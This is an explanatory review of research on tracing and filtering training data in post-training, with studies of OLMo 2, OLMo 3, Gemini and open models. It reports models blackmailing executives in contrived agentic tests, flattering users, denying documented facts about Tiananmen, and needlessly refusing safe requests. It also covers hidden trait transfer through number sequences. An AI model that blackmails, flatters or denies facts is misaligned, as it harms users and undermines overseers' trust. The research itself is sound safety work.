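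The smallest rates depend heavily on the LLM judge that marked the answers. Its marks matched a human's on 90.6 percent of 500 answers, half of which it had marked harmful and half clean. In the real tests nearly all answers are clean, so if the judge wrongly marked even a small share of them as harmful, those errors could make up much of a measured rate of 1 or 2 percent.

### What the best filter left behind

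More than a third of the behaviour remained after the best filter. The model had almost none before DPO, so training on the remaining 348,341 pairs must have produced it. Other ways of changing the data brought the rate below 2 percent, so some of these pairs were probably compliance pairs that the probe had ranked too low to be removed.

Other pairs that contribute to the behaviour may be worth keeping. DPO makes OLMo 2 less likely to refuse in general, and needless refusals of safe requests fell from 14.4 to 6.8 percent during that stage. Pairs that reward a helpful answer over a needless refusal, or an answer that follows the requested format, push the model in roughly the same direction as the harmful pairs. The steering experiment also suggests that the earlier model could already represent the behaviour, so a weak push might be enough to bring it out. Xiao and Aranguri did not separate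 these causes. Repeating DPO on only the pairs whose prompts contain no harmful request would help.

### Why the gradient ranking got worse

Deleting 12,000 pairs by gradient score left 3.10 percent of answers harmful, but deleting 30,000 left 5.78 percent, close to the result of random deletion. Xiao and Aranguri suggest that gradients measure how the loss responds to small changes and become noisy for pairs that differ from the target behaviour. They suggest that similarity between activations reflects meaning and stays reliable further down the ranking.

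This can explain why the improvement would stop, but not why it would reverse. If the extra 18,000 pairs were no better than a random choice, deleting them should have changed the rate little. If they taught refusal, deleting them could raise the rate, but swapping their labels should have raised it too, and the rate for the gradient ranking stayed at about 2.5 percent with swapped labels. Chance differences between training runs are therefore a serious possibility, since the reported intervals cover only variation between prompts. However, the 2.7-point rise is larger than the 1.5 points that separated the three random deletions.

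Deleting more pairs by activation score also does not always reduce harmful compliance. One variant scored each pair by its closest match among the 150 activation differences instead of comparing it with their average. Deleting 3,000, 12,000 and 30,000 pairs by this score resulted in harmful compliance rates of 4.98, 5.86 and 4.52 percent.

### Removing whole source models

Xiao and Aranguri also removed data more broadly, using records of which language model wrote each answer. For each ranking, they found the four models with the largest share of their accepted answers among the top 3,000 pairs. They deleted every pair that contained an answer from any of the four and repeated the DPO stage.

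| Ranking used to choose the four models | Pairs whose accepted answer they wrote | Harmful answers after retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Closest match among 150 differences | 92,622 | 1.17% |
| Probe | 99,004 | 2.33% |
| LLM judge | 32,099 | 3.03% |
| Gradients (LESS) | 49,159 | 3.28% |

The best result was 1.17 percent, 85 percent below the baseline, and the model's mathematics score did not fall. The four source models were Gemma-2-27B, GPT-4o and two versions of InternLM-2.5. GPT-4o was also the grader.

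Dropping four source models beat every deletion or swap of individual pairs, but it also removed far more data. The four models wrote the accepted answer in almost a quarter of all pairs, and the researchers also deleted the pairs in which one of them wrote the rejected answer. The LLM judge's four models wrote about as many accepted answers as there were pairs in the largest deletion of individual pairs. Dropping those models gained only about half a point over deleting individual pairs, which is within the noise. The researchers did not test dropping four source models at random, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from choosing the right ones.

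There are still reasons to expect removing a source to work better than removing individual pairs. The score of a single pair is noisy, and averaging over thousands of answers from the same model cancels much of that noise. A model that complies too readily will also do so in mild ways that a ranking of single pairs won't place near the top. The results fit this account. The four best-chosen models had written the accepted answer in only 1,130 of the top 3,000 pairs, yet removing those models' data reduced the behaviour much more than deleting all 3,000 pairs did, so most of the reduction must have come from pairs further down the ranking.

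### The cost of ranking the pairs

Ranking all the pairs with the finished probe took 12 hours on one H100, a data-centre graphics processor, and cost about $30. Gradients took 128 hours and cost about $320, and the LLM judge cost about $500. These figures leave out the cost of building the probe. To build it, Xiao and Aranguri had two versions of the model answer each of 8,000 prompts 100 times with a formatting instruction and 100 times without, and had an LLM score the 3.2 million answers. That is more than four times as many answers as the judge read to rank the whole dataset. The gradient method used the same 150 prompts as the probe, so its figure leaves out the same cost, but the judge didn't need this step. For a single behaviour, the judge may well be the cheapest of the three.

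### Predicting what a preference dataset will teach

All of this work came after a model had acquired the behaviour. In *Anatomy of Post-Training*, Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026) tried to predict such changes before any DPO training. Most of the team, which includes Aranguri, works at Goodfire. They studied Dolci, Ai2's set of about 260,000 preference pairs for OLMo 3.

The researchers ran the preference pairs through a model that had not yet been trained with DPO and used a sparse autoencoder to break its activations into about 65,000 features, which they grouped into 814 clusters. They then sorted the pairs into 512 topics by the features present in either answer, ignoring which answer was accepted. Within each topic, they measured whether a cluster was more common in accepted answers than in rejected ones, compared with the rest of the dataset. If it was, they predicted DPO would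 strengthen it.

To test the predictions, the researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B with DPO on Dolci and compared its answers before and after training. The predictions accounted for 90 percent of the variation in the actual changes (R² = 0.9). A second method, which started from particular kinds of prompt, reached an R² of 0.58. Many of those kinds of prompt each made up only about 0.1 percent of the data, or roughly 260 pairs.

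The figure of 0.9 is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the researchers used prompts from Dolci itself and measured the change with the same kind of features that had produced the predictions. This is a milder form of checking a retrained model with the probe that selected its data. Standard safety tests gave independent support, since DPO made the models comply with more harmful requests, as the method had predicted.

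Bhalla and colleagues also planted traits. They rewrote about 5 percent of the data so that, for example, the answers mentioned goblins, and the trained model then did so in about half of its answers. They tried four remedies:

1. Deleting the words that carry the trait from the training text.
2. Subtracting a trait score from the training reward, called reward shaping.
3. Steering the model towards the trait during training, so that it has less reason to learn it.
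4. Asking for the trait openly in the training prompts, so that the model learns to show it only on request.

All four reduced the planted traits, but deleting words was less reliable for traits such as cheerfulness that are spread over the whole answer.

The researchers tested ways to reverse the unplanted loss of refusals on four models with 7 to 70 billion weights. Only reward shaping fairly consistently raised refusals of harmful requests without also raising needless ones. Filtering can stop the data from teaching compliance, but reward shaping can push the model towards refusal more strongly than the data do. In *Predictive Data Debugging*, which announces the same work, Goodfire says that training on the "debugged dataset" improves both safety and performance. This overstates what the experiments show about editing the data.

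The method also found habits that few people would think to test for. After DPO, the model flattered users who asked pseudo-profound physics questions, invented web links on sensitive topics, recognised the sources of test questions, and wrote fan fiction in which characters pass gas in a pond and kill the fish. The best remedy reduced each habit on average, but only the reduction in invented links was statistically reliable, and the model still invented some.

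The fan fiction is the clearest case of a trait that persisted after filtering. Bhalla and colleagues used a text search to find and delete the matching pairs, but DPO still strengthened the habit. They then found a much larger group of similar examples in the SFT data from the previous stage. They suggest that the model had already learned the habit from the SFT data and that related pairs in the DPO data were enough to amplify it.

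Goodfire is building these techniques into Silico, a product it sells to developers, so it gains if the methods look effective. Ai2 has an interest in showing that open training data are useful. It described the work in September 2026 without adding new experiments, and claimed only that the researchers traced part of the loss of refusals to Dolci. Because both organizations have a stake in the result, outside groups have reason to repeat the retraining, which they can do because the data and checkpoints are public.

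The evidence for tracing and deleting individual pairs so far covers one behaviour in one family of models. Xiao and Aranguri chose OLMo because, they say, no other recent and competitive open model comes with its post-training data and intermediate checkpoints.

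## Assistant habits that filtering did not remove in OLMo 3

Xiao and Aranguri traced harmful compliance in OLMo 2 to particular preference pairs, but noted that their kind of attribution remained untested on SFT data. In *Data Filtering Works a Lot Worse Than You Would Expect* (2026), Rosser and Lee tried a variant of it and three other kinds of attribution method on OLMo 3's SFT data. They picked seven habits that nobody had planted, deleted the training examples that each method ranked highest, and retrained. The model then refused harmful requests less often, but the other six habits mostly survived. Deleting the same number of examples at random usually worked just as well.

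### A small copy of the SFT stage

*Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) breaks down by source the 2,268,468 SFT examples for the 7B model that reasons before it answers. About 72 percent are problems in mathematics, science or code. Ordinary conversations and prompts meant to teach safe behaviour each make up about 4 percent. Most of the rest are exercises in following precise instructions.

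Rosser and Lee dropped every example longer than 8,192 tokens and sampled about 25,000 of the rest, keeping the proportions of the different categories. They trained a rank-64 adapter on this sample, starting from the mid-trained checkpoint. The resulting model was close to Ai2's published SFT model in how often it wrote the marker that the reasoning version of OLMo 3 uses to close its reasoning before the final answer. The mid-trained model wrote this marker in 53.5 percent of its answers, the adapter-trained model in 97.9 percent and the published SFT model in 99.6 percent.

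The small copy matched the published SFT model much less closely on a broader test, in which a judge rated whether each answer was usable and in the role of an assistant. The published model passed 98 percent of the time, the copy 49 percent and the mid-trained model 14.5 percent. The copy's low pass rate complicates almost every comparison in the study.

### Seven habits and four scoring methods

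To find habits worth studying, Rosser and Lee put large numbers of questions to the models, partly with a search tool called SURF, and kept habits on which the SFT model differed from the mid-trained one:

- using bold type and other structured formatting
- presenting both sides ("on the one hand… but on the other hand…")
- citing ethical frameworks such as utilitarianism
- leaning towards politically liberal answers
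- leaning towards the positions of the Chinese Communist Party
- telling users that their feelings are valid
- refusing potentially harmful requests and steering the user elsewhere

They scored all 25,000 examples for each habit with an LLM judge, a probe, EK-FAC and the activation-shift method. For the probe, they had the larger OLMo 3 32B write answers at both extremes of each rubric, then fitted a classifier to separate the two groups by their activations.

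The judge's instructions were to ignore an example's topic and look for patterns in the answer that might indirectly reinforce the habit, such as accepting flawed premises, deferring to the user and hedging. Those patterns could plausibly teach a model to say "your feelings are valid" or to present both sides, but they have little to do with bold type, so the judge may have ranked the formatting examples badly. The same instructions with a different rubric had worked almost perfectly on the planted financial advice, where the harmful answers were easier to recognise.

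### Deleting the highest-scoring examples

Removing 10 percent of the data deletes 2,500 examples, and removing 25 percent deletes 6,250. Rosser and Lee had expected even 5 or 10 percent to be enough, because the SFT data cover such a wide range of subjects. At 10 percent, no method beat random deletion on any habit except refusal and ethical frameworks. Only the probe did so on ethical frameworks, and that retraining had hardly produced an assistant. At 25 percent, most of each habit remained.

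The clearest example is the habit of telling users that their feelings are valid. About 0.2 percent of the training examples, or roughly 50, contained "valid" together with a word such as "feelings" or "concern", and about 1.2 percent, or 300, contained the word "feeling". Deleting 2,500 examples at random would leave about 45 of the 50, whereas an accurate filter could remove all 50 with the same number of deletions. Yet the models retrained after targeted deletion validated users' feelings as often as before.

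Either the methods missed many of the 50 examples or the model did not need them. A keyword search would certainly have removed the examples, but the four methods did not include one. The rest of the study gives some reason to think the model did not need them.

For one habit, presenting both sides, the researchers deleted training data in steps, following either the judge's ranking or a random order. The habit declined at the same rate in both cases, so the judge's ranking was no better than chance at any step. The decline is most likely because the model had less training and acted less like an assistant in general. The researchers tested only one habit and one method because each deletion order took more than two hours to test.

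### Training on code alone brings most habits back

Rosser and Lee also tested which data were sufficient to produce the habits. They trained one copy of the mid-trained model on only the coding problems in the SFT data, and another on only the reasoning and science problems.

Refusal did not increase in these models, but all the other habits appeared. After training on code alone, OLMo 3 leaned liberal on political questions and presented both sides of an argument, although solved programming exercises contain no political opinions or balanced discussions. Bold type and validating feelings also appeared, though less strongly than after training on the full mixture.

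This result explains why deleting data did not remove the generic habits. Even if a filter removed every conversation in which an assistant presents both sides, the remaining coding examples alone would be enough to produce the habit.

### Removing the bold markers

Bold type is the easiest of the seven habits to find in the training data, because a program can search for the asterisks that mark it. Rosser and Lee removed the asterisks, which did not require ranking examples, but after they retrained the model, the share of answers that used bold did not fall.

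The finding is striking because the model cannot have learned bold type from SFT examples that contain none. However, it may not be reliable. A reader who had an AI model run a quick replication reported that removing the bold markers from the right examples did help. That reader thought the original test had cleaned only the coding data, but the post describes removing every marker from the training data.

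The reader also failed to reproduce the rate of bold use before SFT. In the original measurements, bold use rose from 29 percent of answers before SFT to 96 percent afterwards. In the replication, the mid-trained model already used bold in 69 percent of its answers when given the questions in chat format. The reader warned that the replication could be wrong in subtle ways and asked for the original code. If 69 percent is closer to the truth, most of the habit was present before SFT, and cleaning the SFT data could have removed only the rest.

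### Why refusal was different

Deleting the examples that the judge or the probe ranked highest for refusal did make the retrained model refuse less. The probe worked about as well as the judge and used much less compute. Refusal may have been easier to remove than the other habits because few of the training examples teach it. Ettinger and colleagues list three collections of safety examples, with 89,642 prompts in total. In proportion, the small sample would contain about 1,000 of these, so a filter that deletes 2,500 examples can remove them all. The rest of the data is mostly mathematics and code, where a refusal is rarely appropriate.

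Rosser and Lee also added the top quarter of examples by refusal score to the coding-only training set, which had produced no increase in refusals on its own. The new model refused more often than the one they had trained on the full mixture without its top 10 percent.

The two experiments show that the selected examples contributed to refusal, since the habit weakened without them and appeared when they were added to data that did not produce it. The second experiment is weaker evidence of the ranking's quality, because a random quarter of the data would contain about 250 safety examples, which might also have restored some refusals. Adding a random quarter to the coding data would have tested this.

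The trait that Xiao and Aranguri reduced in OLMo 2 by filtering preference data also concerned whether the model refuses. The two clearest successes on ordinary post-training data therefore both concern refusal. Developers usually teach refusal with dedicated examples, and the other examples seldom involve it.

### Habits taught by SFT and habits evoked by it

Rosser and Lee propose two explanations for the habits that survived. The first is that SFT teaches the habit through an extreme form of redundancy, with the signal spread thinly over all the data. Every coding answer might carry a slight trace of the assistant that wrote it, and the model would learn the habit from these traces combined.

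The second explanation is that the mid-trained model already has one or more assistant personas that include these habits, and fine-tuning on any assistant-like data moves the model into such a persona. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) summarises a view in which the assistant combines fragments of many speakers' personas and inherits whatever values those fragments contain. A political lean could enter this way without any developer or SFT example introducing it.

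A simple formula separates the two. Let u be the share of a model's answers that are proper assistant answers, and t the share of those answers that show the habit. If the habit hardly ever appears in the other answers, the measured rate is

b = u × t.

SFT can raise b by raising t, which means teaching the habit, or by raising u, which means evoking a habit the assistant's character already had. Suppose t stays at 60 percent. The mid-trained model, with u at 14.5 percent, shows the habit in about 9 percent of its answers, and the small copy, with u at 49 percent, shows it in 29 percent. The habit seems to have tripled during SFT, although the assistant's character has not changed. Deleting SFT examples that show the habit can't bring t below its level before SFT, so in this case even a perfect filter would not reduce the habit.

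### Testing the mid-trained model as an assistant

If the second explanation is right, the mid-trained model should show the habits whenever it happens to act as an assistant. Rosser and Lee checked this in three ways.

Starting the mid-trained model's reasoning with just the word "Okay" moved it towards the SFT model on every habit except refusal, which didn't increase. The mid-trained model's own reasoning often opens with this word.

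They also compared only answers that the judge had rated as usable assistant answers, which means measuring t instead of b. Together, the two adjustments closed the whole gap for some habits. A considerable gap remained for bold type, validating feelings and refusal, the same three habits that had been weaker or absent after training on code alone.

Each of the mid-trained model's adjusted scores in this comparison comes from only about 4 to 30 answers, because the researchers generated about 100 per habit and only 4 to 30 percent of its answers were usable. With 15 answers and a true rate of 50 percent, the standard error is about 13 percentage points. The usable answers may also come mainly from the easier questions.

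The third check used answers in which the published SFT model showed a habit. Each answer was cut off just before the habit appeared, and both models were asked to continue it. The mid-trained model produced most of the habits, but not validating feelings or refusal. This test favors the persona explanation because the SFT model wrote the openings. After an answer sets out the arguments for one position, for example, any competent text predictor is likely to turn to the other side. The check shows that the mid-trained model can produce the habits in a suitable context, but it is weaker evidence about whether the model would create that context itself.

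The tests sort the habits as follows.

| Habit | Did targeted deletion beat random deletion? | After training on code alone | Gap between mid-trained and SFT model after the first two checks | Did the mid-trained model continue cut-off answers with the habit? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both sides, ethical frameworks, liberal lean, China-friendly lean | No, apart from one unreliable probe result | Appeared | Small or none | Mostly |
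| Bold type | No | Appeared, but weaker | Considerable | Mostly |
| Validating feelings | No | Appeared, but weaker | Considerable | No |
| Refusal | Yes | Did not increase | Considerable | No |

The four habits in the first row seem to be evoked, while refusal seems to be taught. Validating feelings is harder to classify. The tests suggest that SFT taught it, yet filtering the SFT data did not remove it. The coding data produced part of the habit, so examples about feelings cannot be its only source. Perhaps the model learned the rest from the generally warm manner of the other conversations, or the methods ranked the relevant conversations too low. Rosser and Lee do not settle this case and say that confirming the distinction between taught and evoked habits would take further work.

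### Starting again from before mid-training

The mid-training data contain assistant-like text, as expected if mid-training put the personas in place. Ettinger and colleagues included instruction data and written-out reasoning in the mix to prepare the model for post-training. One source, the Tülu 3 instruction-tuning data from earlier work at Ai2, contributed 1.1 billion tokens. Rosser and Lee's small SFT run used 25,000 examples of no more than 8,192 tokens each, which is at most about 205 million tokens. The model had therefore already read more than five times as much instruction text from Tülu 3 before the run as it would read during it.

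Kyle O'Brien, who is building the AI safety lab Geodesic Research, made a similar point in response to the study. His impression is that much of OLMo's mid-training data resembles the final SFT mixture. He also said that Nathan Lambert, who formerly led OLMo's post-training, told him the boundary between the two stages is blurring.

Because of this overlap, filtering only the SFT data could leave similar examples in mid-training. Rosser and Lee therefore repeated some experiments from the checkpoint before mid-training. That model gave a usable assistant answer only 0.6 percent of the time, and beginning its reasoning with "Okay" did not help. It needed four times as much SFT as the mid-trained model to become a coherent assistant, and it then showed mostly the same habits.

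They tested filtering on two of these habits, presenting both sides and validating feelings. It worked somewhat better than before, especially for validating feelings when they deleted 10 percent of the data, but they still found the effect surprisingly small. Part of this improvement may be illusory, because models that scored lower on the habits often scored lower as assistants too.

Training on a single category of data also had a weaker effect when it started from the earlier checkpoint, with a larger gap between these models and models trained on the full mixture than when training started after mid-training. The researchers suggest that the mid-trained model has a better-formed assistant persona after training on so much worked reasoning, so less SFT is needed to evoke it.

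The rerun is evidence against the simplest version of the persona explanation, in which the habits come only from mid-training, because the model that skipped mid-training still had them. Either pre-training had already supplied most of the persona, or the 25,000 SFT examples can teach the habits in a diffuse way, or both. Mid-training may also make the persona easier to elicit.

The overlap with Tülu 3 also explains less than it seems to. Ettinger and colleagues reused safety prompts from Tülu 3 in the SFT data, so the mid-trained model had probably been trained on some refusals too. Even so, it did not start refusing when the researchers pushed it towards acting as an assistant. Mid-training on examples of a habit is evidently not enough to make the habit part of the persona.

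### Independent evidence that personas form early

*Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues, 2026) examined OLMo 3 7B for traits that exist before post-training. The researchers extracted persona vectors for four traits (evil, sycophantic, impolite and humorous) at 17 points during pre-training. A base model does not follow instructions, so they described a character called Alex who had the trait and had the model write what Alex would do in various situations. For contrast, they did the same with an Alex who had the opposite trait.

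Usable vectors appeared within the first 0.22 percent of pre-training, after about 13 billion of 5.9 trillion tokens. Steering a fully post-trained OLMo 3 with these early vectors made it show more of the trait. The early vectors had a cosine similarity of only about 0.3 with those at the end of pre-training, so later training refined them a great deal. The traits formed at different speeds, and humour had barely emerged when pre-training ended. SFT weakened the steering effect only for impoliteness, and the effects for evil and sycophancy fell at the DPO stage. The main findings held for a second model, Apertus-8B, though early vectors for evil had almost no effect on its post-trained version.

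This supports the claim that post-training works with traits that already exist. It is weaker support for the claim about the habits Rosser and Lee list, since none of the four traits is among them. Steering also shows only that a direction for a trait exists and that researchers can amplify it. An assistant with such a direction may rarely show the trait.

Moskvoretskii and colleagues had a judge sort the base model's sycophantic texts by type, and emotional validation was rare at every stage of pre-training. This fits the finding that SFT taught OLMo 3 to validate feelings, although the choice of prompts may partly explain why validation was rare.

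*The Assistant Axis* (2026) identifies a direction in the activations of post-trained Gemma 2 27B and Llama 3.1 70B that corresponds to their default assistant character. The researchers steered the matching base models with this direction while the models completed phrases such as "My job is to", and the base models tended to answer as helpful kinds of people. The paper concludes that the assistant character draws mainly on helpful and harmless human personas from pre-training, and acquires other associations, such as being an AI, during post-training. Helpful people might well present both sides of an argument, but the experiment does not show that these personas are the source of a particular political lean or a habit of using bold type.

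### How far the result generalises

The small scale of the study may have made the habits look more evoked than they are in the real model. A short run with a rank-64 adapter can change the model only a limited amount, and changes that use existing representations are probably the easiest to make. A full run over 2.27 million examples has far more opportunity to teach specific habits, which filtering the data could then remove. The published SFT model gave usable assistant answers twice as often as the small copy, so full training does something that the small run did not.

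Sampling 1 percent of the data does not by itself make filtering harder, because deleting 10 percent removes the same share of the relevant examples from the sample as from the full dataset. Each example should also matter more in the smaller set. Rosser and Lee attribute the small scale to limits on compute. Their result is good evidence about short fine-tuning runs on a mid-trained checkpoint and weaker evidence about Ai2's actual training.

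The researchers also chose the seven habits by hand, and many chatbots share at least four of them. A persona that forms before SFT is most likely to include such generic habits. Quirks that come from a defect in one dataset may be easier to remove. *Chunky Post-Training* (2026) studied Tülu 3, which Ai2 built by post-training Llama 3.1 on public data, and often traced unintended behaviours to specific patterns in that data. The causes were frequently simple, such as an unnoticed correlation within one dataset or a narrow set of examples that stood in for a broad concept. The study also removed data to test whether these patterns were the cause. Tülu 3 went through a full post-training run, so the difficulty in OLMo 3 is not a general property of post-training.

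One reader called the study's title mildly misleading, and the team accepted that their work has no bearing on filtering pre-training data. The same reader was glad that an experiment had confirmed what practitioners already believed. The experiments removed up to a quarter of the SFT examples and mostly targeted generic habits. Within that range, a developer who dislikes a generic habit would probably do better to test the starting checkpoint for it, with a check such as the "Okay" opening, before trying attribution and retraining.

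## Traits passed on by the model that wrote the training data

Other models wrote the answers in OLMo 3's SFT data. When a teacher model has an unwanted trait, a student model trained on its answers may pick up the trait even if those answers show no sign of it. A filter for the trait will leave those answers in the data. Researchers have tested this on Google's Gemini models, on open models, and on datasets built to hide a preference.

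### What a student learns from a teacher's answers

There are two kinds of distillation. In soft distillation, the student learns to match the probabilities that the teacher gives to every possible next word. In hard distillation, it sees only the text that the teacher wrote. SFT on another model's answers is hard distillation, and the average loss for a prompt, taken over all the answers the teacher might give, splits into two parts:

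average loss = H(teacher) + KL(teacher ‖ student).

The loss is the sum of H, which measures how much the teacher's answers vary, and the KL divergence, which measures how far the student's answers are from the teacher's. The student can't change H, so training lowers the loss only by reducing the KL divergence. This makes the student's answers more like the teacher's in every respect, including tone, word choice and what they leave out. The loss doesn't distinguish the skill the developer wants from the unwanted trait.

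A filter judges answers one at a time, so it can miss evidence that is spread thinly across many of them. If 9,500 ordinary answers are each 1.001 times as likely to come from a teacher with some trait as from a teacher without it, no reader could notice the difference in a single answer. But if the answers are independent, these ratios multiply, and the full set is about 13,000 times as likely to come from a teacher with the trait, which is strong evidence that the teacher has it. Gradient descent doesn't literally do this calculation, but the persona account of fine-tuning predicts something like it, because each example shifts the model towards the kind of character that would have written it.

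### Three unwanted traits in Gemini

Google DeepMind's interpretability team studied three traits that Gemini 3 Flash had after SFT, in a post of June 2026. Each had its own test:

- Negative emotion. The researchers repeatedly told the model that it was wrong, and an LLM judge rated the intensity of its distress from 0 to 10.
- Date confusion. The model summarised documents dated 2026, on 800 prompts, and the judge counted how often it doubted that the year really was 2026.
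- Blackmail. The team used a modified version of a contrived test from Anthropic, in which an AI model with access to a company's email can use an executive's affair as leverage.

The researchers had found that removing examples of negative emotion from Gemini's own SFT data did not work well, because similar behaviour took its place. So they compared two training pipelines. Gemini 3 Flash showed all three traits after Gemini's SFT, while OLMo 3 did not show them after its own. The researchers made Gemini's training more like OLMo's, one component at a time, to see which component made a trait disappear.

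One experiment took 10,000 random prompts from OLMo 3's SFT data and made four versions of the dataset. One version kept the original answers, and the other three had answers from Gemini 3.1 Pro, Kimi K2.5 and GLM 5.1. The pre-trained Gemini 3 Flash was then trained on each version. Date confusion and blackmail persisted when Gemini 3.1 Pro had written the answers and disappeared when the answers were OLMo's originals. The prompts were the same, so the difference must come from the answers. Models trained on Kimi's or GLM's answers also tended to score high or low when Kimi or GLM did.

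However, the students' scores sometimes differed from their teachers'. The teachers doubted the date more often than their students did and blackmailed less often. Negative emotion fell when the prompts changed from Gemini's to OLMo's, but the choice of teacher had little effect on it.

Blackmail is also a hard trait to interpret, because a model has to understand the situation before it can misuse it. OLMo 3 almost never noted the opportunity in its reasoning, and the researchers think limited capability is probably why it doesn't blackmail. The Gemini student trained on OLMo 3's data noticed the opportunity slightly less often than the other Gemini students. It was also the least likely to blackmail when it noticed, so reduced capability doesn't explain the whole drop.

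### Dropping prompts and replacing their answers

The researchers tried to identify which of Gemini 3.1 Pro's answers carried the traits. When they mixed the two sets of answers at random, date confusion rose smoothly with Gemini's share. The blackmail results were noisier, and blackmail seemed to need fewer Gemini answers. Neither trait appeared suddenly, which suggests that many answers each contribute a little.

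Next they guessed at groups of prompts that might matter and used an LLM judge to find them.

| Prompts where either teacher's answer… | Number out of 10,000 |
|---|---|
| refused the request | 210 |
| refused a request from WildGuardMix, a safety dataset | 89 |
| played a role | 540 |
| mentioned a date | 734 |
| mentioned that it might be in a simulation | 2,327 |

For most groups of prompts, the researchers ran the training four ways. Two runs included every prompt, with Gemini's answers for the group and OLMo's for the rest, or the reverse. The other two left the group out and used only Gemini's answers or only OLMo's.

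For date confusion, the important prompts were those whose answers mentioned a date, and for blackmail they were the role-play prompts. Each trait appeared when only those prompts had Gemini's answers, and didn't appear when only those prompts had OLMo's. Dropping the same prompts from the Gemini data had almost no effect.

The difference between dropping and replacing makes sense if the ordinary answers also carry the trait. Suppose the earlier example also includes 500 answers about dates, each 1.05 times as likely to come from a teacher with the trait. Deleting them still leaves odds of 13,000 to 1 in favour of the trait from the other 9,500 answers. Replacing them with answers that count equally strongly against the trait gives odds of about 3 million to 1 the other way. Luo and colleagues saw a similar contrast in ordinary SFT data, where rewriting influential answers changed behaviour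 much more than deleting them.

The experiments show that a developer can control the trait through these groups of prompts. The team describes the groups as necessary and sufficient for the traits, but the model still learns the trait when they are deleted, so they are not necessary in that sense.

The connection between role play and blackmail was not obvious in advance. The researchers think Gemini blackmails because it tends to play along with a scenario, and that the student inherits this tendency. But almost every change to the data affected blackmail, not only the role-play one. Using Gemini's answers on the 89 refusal prompts from WildGuardMix raised the blackmail rate, although they made up less than 1 percent of the data. Because so many small changes affected blackmail, the results are weaker evidence for any single explanation. None of the other groups affected date confusion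 more than their size would predict.

Date confusion may not be specific to Gemini. A reader of Google DeepMind's post ran a quick test on two of Google's open Gemma models and found that they doubted the date, but not much more than a Qwen model did.

### Seven explanations for the failed filters

The team listed seven possible reasons why filtering SFT data works poorly. Its experiments provide evidence against several of them for date confusion and blackmail, but are less conclusive for negative emotion.

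| Explanation | How the trait would survive filtering | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Mild examples | The filter misses faint forms of the trait, which grow into obvious ones | Open |
| Subliminal learning | Answers carry the trait invisibly between models with the same starting weights | Evidence against, since student and teacher started from different weights |
| Persona from pre-training | SFT data teach the model that it is Gemini, and it adopts what it read about Gemini in pre-training | Simple versions unlikely, since the three traits behaved differently |
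| Persona inferred during SFT | The remaining answers still fit an assistant that has the trait | Open, with mild support from the random mixtures |
| Missing guidance | The SFT prompts don't cover the test situation, so the model falls back on pre-training | Unlikely for date confusion and blackmail, open for negative emotion |
| Bad prompts | The choice of prompts produces the trait whoever answers them | Unlikely for date confusion and blackmail, open for negative emotion |
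| Fixed in pre-training | Any SFT data would produce the trait | Unlikely for date confusion and blackmail, while the pre-trained model seems to matter for negative emotion |

The findings on negative emotion are partly inconclusive. OLMo 3 scored significantly lower than Gemini 3 Flash after both had trained on the same OLMo data, so some of the difference must come from what the models learned before SFT.

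The two remaining explanations for date confusion and blackmail are hard to separate. If an answer shows a faint form of the trait, the student could generalise from that answer directly or infer the assistant's whole character from it. Under either explanation, a filter that removes only clear examples would fail. A perfect filter might work if the trait spreads through mild examples, but it would fail if ordinary answers evoke the persona.

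### The same failure in open models

In *GhostBusters*, a November 2026 post, Rosser, Rajamanoharan and Nanda credit Conmy with showing that negative emotion, blackmail and political censorship also pass between models through distillation, even after a filter has removed the obvious examples. Outside researchers can't rerun Gemini's training, but that replication used public models, LoRA training and 20,000 prompts with the same mix as OLMo 3's SFT data.

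For negative emotion, the teacher was Gemma 3 27B and the student was the pre-trained Qwen3.5 9B, from a different developer. The filter deleted all 1,011 answers in which a judge found any negative emotion. The student still scored 0.68 on the scale from 0 to 10, higher than a student of Llama 3.1 70B. Combining several passes of the judge removed 1,988 answers but lowered the score only to 0.63, within the variation between seeds. The traces of distress were faint, with many answers scoring 1 or 2.

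Here the choice of teacher mattered for negative emotion, unlike in Google DeepMind's experiment. The student in that experiment was Gemini, which may have acquired some of the trait in pre-training. A Qwen student is less likely to have done so.

The replication also tested whether the student behaved like Gemma because it had learned that it was Gemma. A student trained without any answers that mentioned Gemma, Google or related names no longer identified itself as Gemma but was just as negative. This is further evidence against the idea that the student adopts a persona it knows by name from pre-training.

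Blackmail transferred from Gemma 4 31B to only one of three student models. Gemma blackmailed almost every time in the version of the test where its assigned goal conflicted with the company's plans. A pre-trained Qwen model trained on its answers did so in 0 to 1 percent of cases, and a small Llama model could hardly follow the scenario. In Nemotron 3 Super, a much larger model that had already gone through post-training, the rate rose from 4.7 percent to 25.8 percent. Deleting the 844 role-play prompts from the training data left the rate at 26.2 percent. Replacing the answers to those prompts with answers from a Qwen model that blackmailed in 2 percent of cases lowered it to 8.7 percent.

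The censorship test is the hardest of the three for a filter because there is almost nothing to remove. The teacher, Qwen3.5 9B, denied documented facts about subjects such as the Tiananmen protests about 44 percent of the time. The student, a pre-trained Llama model with 3 billion weights, denied them about 1 percent of the time before training on the teacher's answers. A classifier found only 4 answers on China-sensitive subjects among the 20,000. When trained without those 4, the student still denied about 35 percent of the facts, so it must have learned the habit from answers about other subjects. Those may include more general political answers, which the classifier would not have flagged.

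Adding 660 questions about China to the training data raised or lowered the student's denial rate, depending on which model answered them. The rate rose to 48 percent with Qwen's answers and fell to about 5 percent with answers from a more honest Gemma model.

### Subliminal learning from number sequences

Hidden transmission is easiest to demonstrate with training text that cannot describe the trait. Cloud and colleagues did this in *Subliminal Learning*, released in 2025 and published in Nature in April 2026. They gave a teacher model a liking for owls, had it continue sequences of numbers, and removed anything other than numbers from its output. A student model trained on these sequences named the owl as its favourite animal more than 60 percent of the time, compared with 12 percent before training. Because the data contained only numbers, a filter that looked for mentions of owls would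 have removed nothing.

The effect depended on the teacher and the student sharing a base model. *Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur and colleagues, 2026) notes that the transfer dropped almost to zero when the researchers trained a Qwen model on data from GPT-4o. This suggests that the numbers carry traces of the teacher's particular weights, since a pattern that meant "owl" should have worked on any capable model.

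Cloud and colleagues also proved that some transfer must occur under idealised conditions. Suppose both models start from the same weights θ₀, and the teacher takes one small training step of size ε on its own loss L, such as a loss that rewards liking owls. With g = ∇L(θ₀), the teacher's weights become θ₀ − εg.

Now give both models some input x, which can be anything. Let J be the table of slopes of the model's outputs on x with respect to its weights. The teacher's outputs then differ from the student's by about −εJg. If the student takes one small step of size η to reduce the squared difference between the two, its weights move by

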